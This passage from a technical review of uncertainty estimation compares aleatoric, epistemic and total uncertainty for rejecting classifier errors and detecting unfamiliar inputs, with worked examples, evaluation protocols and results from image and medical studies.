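A score that detects only the unfamiliar cases declines those 20 first and the familiar cases in random order. At any coverage *c* above 0.8, the classifier retains all 72 correct labels, so its accuracy is 0.72/*c*. Below that, only familiar cases remain, and the expected accuracy is 0.90. The area is

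0.8 × 0.90 + ∫ 0.72/*c* d*c* = 0.72 + 0.72 × ln(1/0.8) = 0.881,

where the integral runs from 0.8 to 1.

A score that detects only the familiar errors declines those 8 first and the other 92 cases in random order. Accuracy is again 0.72/*c* at first, but it levels off at 72/92, or 0.783, because the 20 unfamiliar cases are scattered among the correct labels. The area is

0.92 × 0.783 + ∫ 0.72/*c* d*c* = 0.72 + 0.72 × ln(1/0.92) = 0.780,

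with the integral from 0.92 to 1. (These are the values for a large test set in the same proportions. With exactly 100 cases, the averages are lower by up to 0.002.)

If the evaluator removes the 20 unfamiliar cases, the ranking of the two detectors reverses. The detector of unfamiliar cases now rejects familiar cases at random and scores 0.900, while the detector of familiar errors rejects them in the ideal order and scores 0.995.

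Both results follow from one formula. If *A* is the accuracy without rejection and a score perfectly detects a share *f* of all cases, every one of them an error, and ranks the rest at random, the area is

*A* × (1 − ln(1 − *f*)).

Since *A* is the same for both scores, the score that detects the larger group performs better. In the table, the 80 familiar cases stay fixed and only the number of unfamiliar cases changes.

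| Unfamiliar cases added | Accuracy, none declined | Area, unfamiliar cases declined first | Area, familiar errors declined first | Ideal area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.899 | 0.943 | 0.989 |
| 8 | 0.82 | 0.896 | 0.896 | 0.982 |
| 20 | 0.72 | 0.881 | 0.780 | 0.957 |
| 80 | 0.45 | 0.762 | 0.473 | 0.809 |

The scores tie when there are as many unfamiliar cases as familiar errors, so which one wins depends on the share of unfamiliar cases the evaluator put in the test set. Replacing the area with the AUGRC (lower is better) doesn't remove this dependence. With the 20 unfamiliar cases included, the AUGRC is 0.068 for the detector of unfamiliar cases and 0.111 for the detector of familiar errors. Without them, the values are 0.050 and 0.005.

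Aleatoric and total uncertainty each detect some errors on familiar inputs and some unfamiliar inputs. If adding the epistemic part improves the ranking of one group and worsens the ranking of the other, an evaluator can make either score look better by changing the proportion of unfamiliar inputs in the test set.

### Why total uncertainty has no guarantee here

With unfamiliar cases mixed in, rejecting cases in order of their true chance of error, highest first, still gives the largest expected area under the curve. But total uncertainty no longer estimates that chance. The definition by Hofman and colleagues assumes that one of the ensemble's predictions is true. Every prediction divides all its probability among the listed diagnoses, so the ensemble cannot represent the possibility that the right diagnosis is not on the list. With eight diagnoses, the zero-one version of total uncertainty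 cannot exceed 0.875, while the true loss for an unseen disease is always 1. If all the members give a lesion caused by an unseen disease a 95% probability of being a mole, its total uncertainty is 0.05, and the classifier keeps it among its most certain cases.

Better training on the listed diagnoses would not solve this. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* proves that rejecting cases by their top probability can give arbitrarily bad decisions when the test set contains an unseen class, even if the probabilities are perfect for the listed classes. This happens because the classifier learns only how the listed classes compare with one another. The table shows an example for a perfectly trained classifier whose only classes are moles and melanomas.

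| Lesion | True chance of mole, melanoma, unlisted disease | Classifier's output for mole, melanoma | Estimated chance of error | True chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55, 0.45, 0 | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.055, 0.045, 0.90 | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.945 |
| 3 | 0.095, 0.005, 0.90 | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.905 |

Every perfectly trained member gives lesions 1 and 2 the same probabilities, so the two lesions have the same aleatoric uncertainty and the same total uncertainty. Under either ranking, lesion 3 is rejected last, although it should be rejected well before lesion 1.

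To correct the estimate, a developer needs the probability *u* that the disease isn't on the list. The chance of error is then

1 − (1 − *u*) × maxₖ *p̄*ₖ,

which equals the zero-one version of total uncertainty only when *u* is zero. This probability depends on the mixture too. If a share *π* of patients is unfamiliar, and an image is *r* times as likely to occur among them as among familiar patients, then

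*u* = *πr* / (*πr* + 1 − *π*).

No single ranking is best for every mixture of familiar and unfamiliar patients. For an image with a top probability of 0.95 and *r* = 6, *u* is 0.60 and the chance of error is 0.62 when 20% of patients are unfamiliar. The classifier should then decline this image before the ambiguous mole, whose chance of error is 0.45. When 5% are unfamiliar, *u* is 0.24 and the image's chance of error is 0.28, so the classifier should decline the mole first.

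In *Unified uncertainty calibration*, Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023) give the classifier an extra output for "none of these". They have no unfamiliar images to train it on, so they take the 5% of familiar validation images that look most unusual by some epistemic score and relabel them as the extra class. The classifier then learns how to weigh that score against its scores for the listed classes. The probability of "none of these" therefore depends on only a guess, based on familiar images, about what unfamiliar ones will look like.

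This limit is general. *SCOD* proves that, without assumptions about the distributions, no learning method can guarantee a nearly optimal rule from any amount of familiar data alone. *SCOD* and *Plugin estimators* therefore also describe methods that learn from an unlabelled mixture of familiar and unfamiliar cases, such as a clinic might collect after it starts using the classifier.

Ensemble members may still disagree about an unseen disease, which raises its total uncertainty, but nothing in the training forces them to.

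### One curve for the mixed set

Evaluators use three main protocols for test sets with unfamiliar inputs. The simplest is to draw one accuracy-rejection curve for the whole mixture and count every retained case of an unseen disease as an error. This curve shows the accuracy a hospital with that mixture of patients would get at each rejection rate, but it doesn't separate errors on known diseases from retained cases of unseen ones.

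*Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* argues that the distinction between errors on familiar inputs and unfamiliar inputs may not matter if the classifier should decline both. A score that mixes aleatoric with epistemic uncertainty may then do no harm. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) takes this approach further and represents every change in the data by two distributions, one for correct predictions and one for wrong ones. The argument is weaker when the two cases need different responses, as in a hospital that would order a biopsy for an ambiguous mole but send a patient with a disease outside the classifier's classes to a specialist.

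The area under the curve for a mixture is hard to compare across test sets. *A Call to Reflect* trained a small network on CIFAR-10, then added images from three other collections and ranked the mixture by top softmax probability. The network classified about 94% of the 9,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The table converts the reported error areas to AU-ARC and adds the ideal area, which follows from the number of images in each set.

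| Unfamiliar images | Number | Share of the mixture | AU-ARC | Ideal area | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (objects in other categories) | 10,000 | 54% | 0.774 | 0.817 | 0.043 |
| TinyImageNet (small photographs of objects) | 10,000 | 54% | 0.802 | 0.817 | 0.015 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 26,032 | 75% | 0.571 | 0.591 | 0.020 |

The shortfall from the ideal suggests that house numbers are easier to reject than objects from CIFAR-100. The area alone makes them look far harder to reject, but it is low mainly because there are so many house numbers.

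The same study also compared aleatoric with total uncertainty on these mixtures, using 50 dropout passes per image. With house numbers, the area was 0.571 for aleatoric uncertainty and 0.566 for total. With the other two collections, the area was larger for aleatoric uncertainty by 0.003 or less. When the network was trained on CIFAR-100 instead, the area was larger for total uncertainty by 0.001 to 0.004. The differences are small and go in both directions, so they give no reason to prefer either score for a mixed set.

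When the study tests new classes, it removes familiar errors from the mixture, on the grounds that penalizing a score for missing them would dilute the intended focus on new classes. In the 100-case example, this would leave 72 correctly labeled familiar cases and 20 unfamiliar ones. The detector of unfamiliar cases would then rank them ideally, with an area under the curve of 0.974, while the detector of familiar errors would do no better than chance, at 0.783. A curve drawn this way measures how well a score separates unfamiliar cases from correctly labeled familiar ones, not the accuracy a hospital's patients would get.

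*From Misclassifications to Outliers* defines coverage differently, as the share of familiar cases retained, so declining an unfamiliar case doesn't reduce coverage. With this definition, and taking the lowest error rate at each coverage, the detector of unfamiliar cases in the 100-case example scores 0.900 instead of 0.881, and the detector of familiar errors scores 0.779 instead of 0.780. This definition suits an evaluator who wants to know how many familiar patients still get an automatic diagnosis, but not one who is planning staff time, since a doctor has to see the unfamiliar cases.

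### AUROC for familiar against unfamiliar

Another common protocol ignores diagnoses. In *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification*, Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2025) label familiar images 0 and unfamiliar ones 1, then use each image's uncertainty to predict the label. The positives in their AUROC are therefore unfamiliar images, not errors. They take better detection of unfamiliar images as a sign of better uncertainty estimates.

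In the 100-case example, this AUROC is 1 for the score that detects unfamiliar cases and 0.45 for the score that detects familiar errors. The second score does worse than chance because it ranks all 8 familiar errors above every unfamiliar case. A score that ranks all 28 errors first, in random order, has the ideal accuracy-rejection curve but an AUROC of only 0.95.

The AUROC doesn't change when an evaluator adds more unfamiliar cases of the same kind, because it compares one unfamiliar case with one familiar case at a time. It is therefore better than the mixed curve for comparing results across test sets of different composition. Wang and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which does depend on the share of positives. The AUROC measures only detection, so it can be high even when errors on familiar cases are ranked poorly.

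*Augmenting Softmax Information* shows that a score can get better at detecting unfamiliar inputs while becoming less useful. It compared the top softmax probability with the energy score, which is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of a network's raw class scores. The network was trained to classify photographs into 200 categories, and the unfamiliar images were of plants from the iNaturalist collection. Energy was better at separating unfamiliar images from all familiar ones. But the two scores were nearly equal at separating unfamiliar images from correctly classified familiar ones, with an AUROC of 0.941 for energy and 0.942 for the softmax probability. Energy was worse at separating misclassified familiar images from correctly classified ones, with an AUROC of 0.821 against 0.904. Its advantage in detection came from giving misclassified familiar images scores closer to those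 of correctly classified ones.

Wang and colleagues' unfamiliar images also include pictures with valid labels. One of their sets, CIFAR-10-C, contains CIFAR-10 photographs with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. A slightly corrupted photograph of a cat still shows a cat. If the ensemble labels it correctly and has good reason to be confident, this protocol penalises the low uncertainty, whereas an accuracy-rejection curve with failure labels would reward it.

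### A joint cost for both failures

A third protocol gives each failure its own cost. Let *w* be the cost of retaining an unfamiliar case and 1 − *w* the cost of retaining a mislabelled familiar case. At each rejection rate, the joint risk is

[(1 − *w*) × familiar errors retained + *w* × unfamiliar cases retained] / all cases retained.

*Plugin estimators* averages the joint risk over rejection rates. Its main experiments use *w* = 0.75 and equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar cases. At *w* = 0.5, the joint risk is half the ordinary error rate, so it ranks scores in the same order as the mixed curve.

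The table gives the results of the three protocols for the 100-case example, along with the curve for the familiar cases alone. A lower joint cost is better.

| Declined first | AU-ARC, familiar cases only | AU-ARC, mixed set | AUROC, unfamiliar cases positive | Average joint cost, *w* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No particular cases (random order) | 0.900 | 0.720 | 0.50 | 0.170 |
| The 20 unfamiliar cases | 0.900 | 0.881 | 1.00 | 0.041 |
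| The 8 familiar errors | 0.995 | 0.780 | 0.45 | 0.163 |
| All 28 errors, in random order | 0.995 | 0.957 | 0.95 | 0.026 |

The choice of *w* can change which detector is better even when the mixture stays the same. The detector of unfamiliar cases and the detector of familiar errors tie at *w* = 0.33, where retaining an unfamiliar case counts about half as much as retaining a familiar error. At *w* = 0.25, the detector of familiar errors is better, with a joint cost of 0.057 against 0.079.

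An evaluator has to state these costs explicitly, which is an advantage over a single curve that implicitly weights all errors equally. But using one cost for every unseen disease is still crude, because labelling an unlisted cancer as a mole could be fatal, while labelling an unlisted harmless cyst as a mole may do no harm.

*Plugin estimators* also derives the best rule for a version of the problem with fixed penalties. Let *d* be the penalty for declining a familiar case, *b* the penalty for retaining an unfamiliar one, and 1 − *d* − *b* the penalty for mislabelling a familiar one. Declining an unfamiliar case costs nothing. Let *p*(*x*) be the density of familiar inputs at *x* and *q*(*x*) the density of unfamiliar ones. Then retaining *x* contributes

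(1 − *d* − *b*) × *p*(*x*) × (1 − *m*(*x*)) + *b* × *q*(*x*)

to the total cost, where *m*(*x*) is the highest true probability among the listed classes, and declining it contributes *d* × *p*(*x*). Dividing both by *p*(*x*) shows that the classifier should decline whenever

(1 − *d* − *b*) × (1 − *m*(*x*)) + *b* × *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*) > *d*.

If *b* is zero, this is Chow's rule with a different threshold. If *d* + *b* = 1, the rule doesn't penalize mislabelling familiar cases and depends only on the density ratio *q*/*p*. With *d* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.5, the classifier rejects the ambiguous mole even if no unfamiliar disease looks like it. It also rejects a lesion with a top probability of 0.95 if *q*/*p* exceeds 0.16.

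Nobody knows *q*, however. A clinic can choose its penalties, but as *Augmenting Softmax Information* points out, it cannot control how many unfamiliar cases arrive and probably knows little about the number. Estimates of the density ratio also vary in quality. *Plugin estimators* combined the top softmax probability with a score based on a network's internal features, using ImageNet photographs as the familiar images. The average joint cost fell from 0.241 to 0.145 when the unfamiliar images were celebrity faces, but rose from 0.220 to 0.252 when they were textures.

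Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz use a similar-looking measure, the error rate over the listed classes plus "none of these". It counts declining a familiar case as an error even when the classifier would have mislabelled it, so selective prediction on familiar patients cannot lower the error rate. In the 100-case example, declining only the 20 unfamiliar cases reduces the number of errors from 28 to 8, but declining only the 8 mislabelled familiar cases instead leaves it at 28.

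*From Misclassifications to Outliers* uses two scores, one for unfamiliarity and one for likely errors, and retains a case only if it passes a threshold on each. It calculates the area under the curve using the pair of thresholds with the lowest error rate at each coverage. In one experiment, two networks trained on CIFAR-100 were first evaluated on each task separately. One was better at ranking its errors on familiar inputs, and the other was better at detecting handwritten digits as unfamiliar. The two-score measure favoured the first network. A different mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs could favour the other network, because the measure still counts each retained unfamiliar case as one error.

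Choosing the best thresholds in hindsight also makes the result optimistic, because adding a second score can then never make the area worse. In a fairer test, the same study chose thresholds using CIFAR-10 images as the unfamiliar cases, then applied them to a mixture in which the unfamiliar cases were handwritten digits. It measured the F1 score, which balances the share of retained cases that are familiar and correctly labeled against the share of familiar cases that are retained and correctly labeled. Using both scores gave an F1 of 0.260, compared with 0.244 and 0.249 for the individual scores. With thresholds chosen on the digits, both scores together would have reached 0.319, so not knowing which unfamiliar images would arrive lowered F1 by more than the second score raised it.

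## Which uncertainty best singles out unfamiliar inputs?

The argument for epistemic uncertainty is that an ensemble's members all fit the same training images, so they tend to give similar answers for images like those, but training doesn't ensure that they agree on other images. On an unfamiliar image, they may be confident of different labels, as they were for patient B. If the members disagree in this way on most unfamiliar images, epistemic uncertainty should identify those images best. Total uncertainty should do nearly as well because it includes the epistemic part, and aleatoric uncertainty should miss many of them.

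Researchers have tested this expectation mainly on photographs. They usually report a detection AUROC, which treats the unfamiliar images as the positives. The results only partly support the expectation.

### Comparing measures of disagreement

Hofman and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested whether epistemic uncertainty was higher on three unfamiliar datasets: CIFAR-100, house numbers (SVHN) and photographs of places (Places365). The table gives the detection AUROC for ensembles, averaged over three runs.

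| Unfamiliar images | Log loss (mutual information) | Brier loss | Zero-one loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.860 | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| Places365 | 0.856 | 0.846 | 0.758 |
| House numbers | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.776 |

Mutual information also performed best with dropout (0.829 to 0.837) and with a Laplace approximation (0.845 to 0.865). The zero-one version, which measures only disagreement about the label, performed worst.

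All three columns report versions of epistemic uncertainty. The comparison leaves out aleatoric and total uncertainty, so it gives no reason to prefer mutual information to either of them. Hofman and colleagues also warn that any detection AUROC depends on the kind of unfamiliar image in the test as well as on the uncertainty score.

### Aleatoric scores that did as well or better

*From Risk to Uncertainty* (2024) compared the three kinds of uncertainty using ensembles of 20 networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. It predicted that aleatoric uncertainty would probably fail to detect unfamiliar images. Some of the unfamiliar images were slightly blurred copies of familiar ones and still had valid labels.

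| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Detection AUROC, aleatoric | Epistemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Blurred CIFAR-10 | 0.844 | 0.878 | 0.859 |
| CIFAR-10 | Blurred CIFAR-100 | 0.945 | 0.957 | 0.954 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.911 | 0.901 | 0.909 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.945 | 0.933 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-100 | Blurred CIFAR-10 | 0.880 | 0.854 | 0.903 |
| CIFAR-100 | Blurred CIFAR-100 | 0.714 | 0.776 | 0.742 |
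| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.794 | 0.727 | 0.793 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.849 | 0.740 | 0.846 |

Epistemic uncertainty was best when the only change was blur. In all four tests with sharp images of new classes, it was worst, and aleatoric uncertainty was narrowly ahead of total. The paper's explanation is that the formulas assume every image has true probabilities for the listed classes. In a classifier of cats and dogs, a rare breed of dog has such probabilities but a pigeon does not, so the ensemble's estimate of how far its prediction is from the truth means little for the pigeon. The two tests that combine blur with new classes do not fit this explanation neatly, because epistemic uncertainty came first in one and last in the other.

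The table is less useful for comparing aleatoric with total uncertainty because the two columns overlap. Each column averages several ways of computing the same quantity, and one version in the aleatoric column is the entropy of the average prediction, which is total uncertainty under the usual formulas.

In *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024) trained ensembles of ten networks on each of four image collections and tested each uncertainty score separately on 16 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar collections. Total uncertainty had the best average detection AUROC. Aleatoric uncertainty also did better than the epistemic scores, and an epistemic score came first for only one of the 16 pairs. On the corrupted photographs of CIFAR-10-C, however, epistemic scores did better than the others at intermediate levels of severity,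 though this advantage disappeared at the highest level.

Their study also shows that the choice between aleatoric and total uncertainty matters more for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. The two ranked the CIFAR-10 test images in nearly the same order. On photographs from LSUN, an unfamiliar collection, the rank correlations between most uncertainty scores were much lower. The similar rankings on familiar images fit their accuracy-rejection results, where the area under the curve up to a rejection rate of 50% averaged 0.902 for total uncertainty and 0.901 for aleatoric.

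*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* repeated the comparison on ImageNet, with equal numbers of ordinary and corrupted photographs. The second of five corruption levels already reduced accuracy by 27%. One of the methods tested puts an approximate Gaussian process, which gives a distribution over the outputs, on the last layer of a network. With this method, average entropy (the aleatoric estimate) had a higher detection AUROC than either total uncertainty or mutual information (the epistemic estimate) at all five levels. With dropout, mutual information had the highest AUROC at the mildest level, and total uncertainty had the highest at the other four. Average entropy did better than mutual information from the third level on. Across all the methods that produce several predictions per image, the paper found aleatoric estimates "almost always better" than epistemic ones at detection.

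Total uncertainty was usually close to aleatoric uncertainty or ahead of it, so these results don't show that aleatoric uncertainty is the better measure. They do contradict the idea that disagreement is the component of uncertainty that detects new classes. Disagreement had an advantage mostly on degraded images of known classes, many of which a classifier can still label correctly.

### Ensembles, distilled models and dropout

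Wang and colleagues compared epistemic with total uncertainty, again with CIFAR-10 as the familiar images and house numbers as the unfamiliar ones. They used ensembles of five networks and also trained a single "distilled" network to imitate each ensemble by predicting a range for every class probability. The distilled network's epistemic uncertainty is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy that these ranges allow. VGG16 and ResNet50 are two standard network designs.

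| Model | Detection AUROC, epistemic | Detection AUROC, total |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ensemble | 0.900 | 0.915 |
| VGG16, distilled network | 0.936 | 0.925 |
| VGG16, dropout | 0.514 | 0.891 |
| VGG16, single network | none | 0.894 |
| ResNet50, ensemble | 0.895 | 0.949 |
| ResNet50, distilled network | 0.967 | 0.948 |
| ResNet50, single network | none | 0.936 |

For both ensembles, total uncertainty detected unfamiliar inputs better than epistemic uncertainty did. The ResNet50 members all started from the same kind of pretrained network, which may have limited how much their predictions differed. The total uncertainty of one such network, which has no epistemic part, detected house numbers better than the disagreement among five. For the distilled networks, epistemic uncertainty was the better detector, so a different measure of it can do better than mutual information.

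The dropout result is hard to reconcile with the one from Hofman and colleagues. Both groups trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on images of house numbers, but mutual information from dropout scored 0.835 for Hofman's group and 0.514, almost chance, for Wang's. Wang and colleagues suspect that their dropout passes differed too little from one another. A developer who relies on disagreement between passes should therefore first check that the passes disagree.

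Wang and colleagues also drew accuracy-rejection curves under a change of scanner, using Camelyon17, a collection of lymph node slides from breast cancer patients. They trained a classifier to separate tumour from normal tissue on slides from three Dutch centres with one make of scanner, then tested it on slides from two centres with other makes. The curves plot balanced accuracy, which gives tumour and normal tissue equal weight. For the ensemble, the area under the curve on the new scanners' slides was 0.959 with epistemic uncertainty and 0.966 with total uncertainty. On familiar slides the two were closer, at 0.974 and 0.977. The distilled network scored 0.971 on the new scanners' slides with either type of uncertainty. These areas measure how well each uncertainty score finds errors, not how well it finds unfamiliar slides, and the study doesn't report areas for aleatoric uncertainty.

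### Conflict, agreement and hesitation

Disagreement among its members is only one way an ensemble can respond to an unfamiliar image. Suppose five members trained only on moles and melanomas classify images of three lesions from another disease.

| Members' probabilities of melanoma | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three at 0.99, two at 0.01 | 0.056 | 0.618 | 0.674 |
| All five at 0.99 | 0.056 | 0 | 0.056 |
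| All five at 0.55 | 0.688 | 0 | 0.688 |

The expectation that epistemic uncertainty will do best holds only for the lesion in the first row. In the second row, all the members confidently make the same wrong prediction. Aldomà and colleagues call such cases unknown unknowns, and every score computed from the members' outputs misses them. The members share their training images and usually their design, so they can easily learn the same shortcut, such as treating any dark irregular patch as melanoma.

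The lesion in the third row lies near the boundary between the two classes. It may have some features of each, or too few of either to classify it. Every member assigns similar probabilities to both classes, which raises the aleatoric estimate even though the lesion is not truly ambiguous between a mole and a melanoma. Total uncertainty is high in both the first and third rows, which may be why it is a fairly safe choice when the kind of unfamiliar image isn't known in advance. *From Risk to Uncertainty* recommends it for that reason.

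High aleatoric uncertainty is useful for detecting unfamiliar images only if familiar images seldom cause it. If every unfamiliar image lands near a decision boundary, and a share *s* of the familiar images is just as ambiguous while the rest are clear, the detection AUROC of aleatoric uncertainty is 1 − *s*/2, because a tie counts as half. The AUROC is 0.99 if 2% of the familiar images are ambiguous and 0.80 if 40% are. Schweighofer and colleagues suggest that low noise in their datasets may explain why aleatoric uncertainty did so well. Skin clinics see many lesions for which two diagnoses are plausible, so results from clean photographs may overstate how well aleatoric uncertainty would work there.

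Ensemble members can also disagree about familiar images. In another experiment, *From Risk to Uncertainty* trained 20 networks on CIFAR-10 but withheld one class from each of six of them. Those six could never label their missing class correctly, so the ensemble disagreed about ordinary pictures. For finding errors on familiar images, aleatoric uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.937 (with errors as the positives), compared with 0.832 for epistemic and 0.911 for total uncertainty, so adding the epistemic part made the ranking worse here.

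### The limit on disagreement

Aldomà and colleagues point out that an ensemble of *M* members can express only a limited amount of disagreement. The limit follows from the formula for mutual information. Each member's own probability is part of the average, so the average for any class is at least 1/*M* times what that member gives it:

*p̄*ₖ ≥ *p*ᵐₖ / *M*, so ln(*p*ᵐₖ / *p̄*ₖ) ≤ ln *M*.

Mutual information is a weighted average of these logarithms, so it cannot exceed ln *M*, which is 1.609 for five members and 2.303 for ten. An ensemble reaches this limit only if no two members give any probability to the same class. An image cannot score above the limit however unfamiliar it is, so images with very different degrees of unfamiliarity can have similar values.

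The limit probably explains little of the evidence above. Entropy also has a limit, ln *K* for *K* classes, and with 20 members and ten classes it is the lower of the two. *From Risk to Uncertainty* used this combination when it trained on CIFAR-10, and disagreement still did worse than aleatoric uncertainty on new classes. The number of members matters more when there are fewer members than classes, for example five members and the eight diagnoses of the skin challenge.

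### Four-fifths photographs, one-fifth house numbers

Aldomà and colleagues used five small networks and a test set of 80% CIFAR-10 photographs and 20% house numbers, and sorted the images by bounds on total entropy. The house numbers tended to be among the most uncertain images, but so were many CIFAR-10 photographs, and the house numbers in that group did not have systematically higher epistemic uncertainty. Rejecting the most uncertain images would therefore have rejected many valid photographs along with the house numbers.

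They then varied the proportions. As the share of house numbers grew, the average epistemic uncertainty at a given level of aleatoric uncertainty fell. The house numbers must have caused less disagreement than CIFAR-10 photographs with the same aleatoric uncertainty, which is the opposite of what one would expect. When they replaced the house numbers with photographs that had added noise, the noisy and clean images were even harder to tell apart.

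The same study ranked images from the 80/20 mixture by each score, rejected them in that order, and plotted accuracy on those that remained. Epistemic uncertainty gave the weakest curve, and aleatoric uncertainty and the top softmax probability both did better.

That ranking is weaker evidence about unfamiliar inputs than it looks. The individual networks classified only about 68% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, though the ensemble was somewhat more accurate. At 68% accuracy, misclassified photographs would make up about 26% of the mixture, compared with 20% for house numbers. A score could therefore do well on this curve mainly by detecting misclassified photographs.

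### Uncertainty about the label

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better estimates would not solve the problem. A score based on a classifier's outputs measures uncertainty about which of its labels to assign, not whether the image came from another distribution. A network trained to tell cats from dogs may classify an airplane as a dog with high confidence, because its training did not require it to learn what distinguishes an airplane from both.

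Experiments with ImageNet photographs tested two cases: familiar images that make a classifier uncertain, and unfamiliar images that cause no extra uncertainty. Some ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so a classifier is rightly unsure which label to give them. When only these photographs served as the familiar set, the AUROC for detecting images from a collection of new classes was around 0.6. In the second case, a group of pictures of striped textures caused no more uncertainty than ordinary ImageNet photographs, and every score detected them about as well as chance.

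Li and colleagues also set a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images. At that threshold, the output-based scores accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images, averaged over 14 networks and several unfamiliar collections. In a clinic with 950 patients whose images are familiar and 50 whose images are not, a classifier with those rates would reject about 48 familiar images and still label more than 30 unfamiliar ones.

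They argue against epistemic uncertainty because it shrinks as the training set grows. With unlimited familiar data, training would fully determine the model's weights, so the plausible models would be identical and would agree on every image, including unfamiliar ones. To illustrate this, they fitted a Laplace approximation to a single linear layer that separated airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, detection got worse and approached that of a model with no epistemic uncertainty.

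This argument is strongest for models with few free weights, like that linear layer. A large network may have many settings of its weights that agree on every familiar image but differ on unfamiliar ones. Its ensemble could then keep disagreeing about unfamiliar images no matter how much familiar data it was trained on. This isn't guaranteed, and the results for new classes above give little reason to expect it.

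A classifier with a "none of these" class also predicts whether an input belongs to any of the known classes, but it needs training examples of the extra class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, because they resemble cups, but it failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

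Another approach trains the classifier to make uncertain predictions on a collection of outside images. This improved the detection of most new classes but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on images of known classes under changed conditions. For a hospital that wants its classifier to work with a new scanner, the loss might well outweigh the gain.

### Distances between features

If uncertainty about the label is the wrong quantity, a developer can try to measure directly how unusual the image is. The common method uses the features of a trained network, which are the numbers in its last layer before the raw class scores. Let *f* be the features of an image, *μ*_c the average features of the training images in class *c*, and *Σ* a matrix that describes how the features vary together. The Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is

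*d* = min_c (*f* − *μ*_c)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*_c).

The distance is larger for deviations in directions where the training images rarely vary. An image far from every class may be unfamiliar.

The method can detect only differences that appear in the features. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Its training had not required it to tell dogs from cats, so their features overlapped, and the distance had a detection AUROC of 0.537. On larger networks, they trained a separate detector on features from both familiar and unfamiliar images, which no developer could do in practice. Even this detector could not fully separate the two for the hardest collections, and it still fell more than 5% short of perfect with the largest model they tried, which was pretrained on internet images.

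Irrelevant features cause further errors. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions that best separated a given unfamiliar collection, the detection AUROC rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But directions chosen for one collection made the distance worse at detecting others, so a hospital using this method would have to know in advance which unfamiliar images to expect.

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* found a similar dependence. Mahalanobis distance was the best of 18 methods at detecting corrupted photographs at the second severity level, but it had been tuned on that level. It had no advantage at the third level. Another method based on feature density came last, with a detection AUROC of 0.675.

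Errors in building the test can change the score by more than any of these differences. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that a widely used benchmark included one of the training classes among its unfamiliar images. Correcting this raised the detection AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

### Densities of images

Aldomà and colleagues propose a more ambitious remedy: modelling *p*(*x*), the probability density of the images themselves, alongside the classifier's label probabilities. A low density would show that an image is outside the domain, even if every member were certain of its label. In the 80/20 experiment, multiplying the top probability by each image's true density gave a much better curve. This result is an upper bound, because nobody knows the true density in practice, and they concede that learning one for complex images remains very hard. Earlier image models they cite sometimes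 gave unfamiliar images a higher density than familiar ones, partly because simple images tend to get high densities.

Li and colleagues argue that the best ranking uses the density ratio *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*), where *q* is the density of unfamiliar inputs and *p* is the density of familiar ones, so even a perfect estimate of *p*(*x*) would not be the right score. In their example with a single measurement, familiar cases follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar cases follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1.

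The true familiar density ranks cases by their distance from 0, so −2 and 2 get the same score, although −2 is almost certainly familiar. Its detection AUROC is 0.855. A badly wrong model that puts the familiar cases far to the left ranks all cases from low to high, which is the best possible order here, and its AUROC is 0.921.

The same thing happened with real features when Li and colleagues fitted a bell-shaped density to each ImageNet class, then deliberately made the fit worse by moving *Σ* towards a matrix that treats all directions alike. Detection improved at every step. *Decodable but Not Detectable* reports independent support for this effect. Li and colleagues also found that image models that fit photographs of faces better were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images, and that a modern diffusion model could fail badly.

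A score that measures only unfamiliarity can also give a poor accuracy-rejection curve on familiar inputs. Mahalanobis distance, one such score, came last of the 18 methods in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* at rejecting likely errors on familiar photographs. Its rank correlation with an ordinary network's uncertainty was only 0.15. The benchmark presents this low correlation as a strength, because the two scores carry different information, and suggests using them together.

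## What have tests on medical classifiers found?

Khalin and colleagues compared aleatoric, epistemic and total uncertainty on the same medical cases, and total uncertainty came closest to the ideal rejection curve in all three tasks. The comparison measured how well each score finds errors, using test cases from the same collections as the training data. Other medical studies mostly compare epistemic uncertainty with either aleatoric or total uncertainty, but not both, or compare methods such as dropout and ensembles. Some also test whether a score detects unfamiliar inputs.

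### Aleatoric uncertainty from expert votes

The first task is to classify photographs of blood samples by whether the red cells have clumped together. Six experts labelled each image and could express doubt or abstain. Experts tend to disagree about ambiguous images, so Khalin and colleagues used the votes to estimate aleatoric uncertainty. They trained an ensemble on yes-or-no labels, then trained a copy of it further to predict the experts' average vote.

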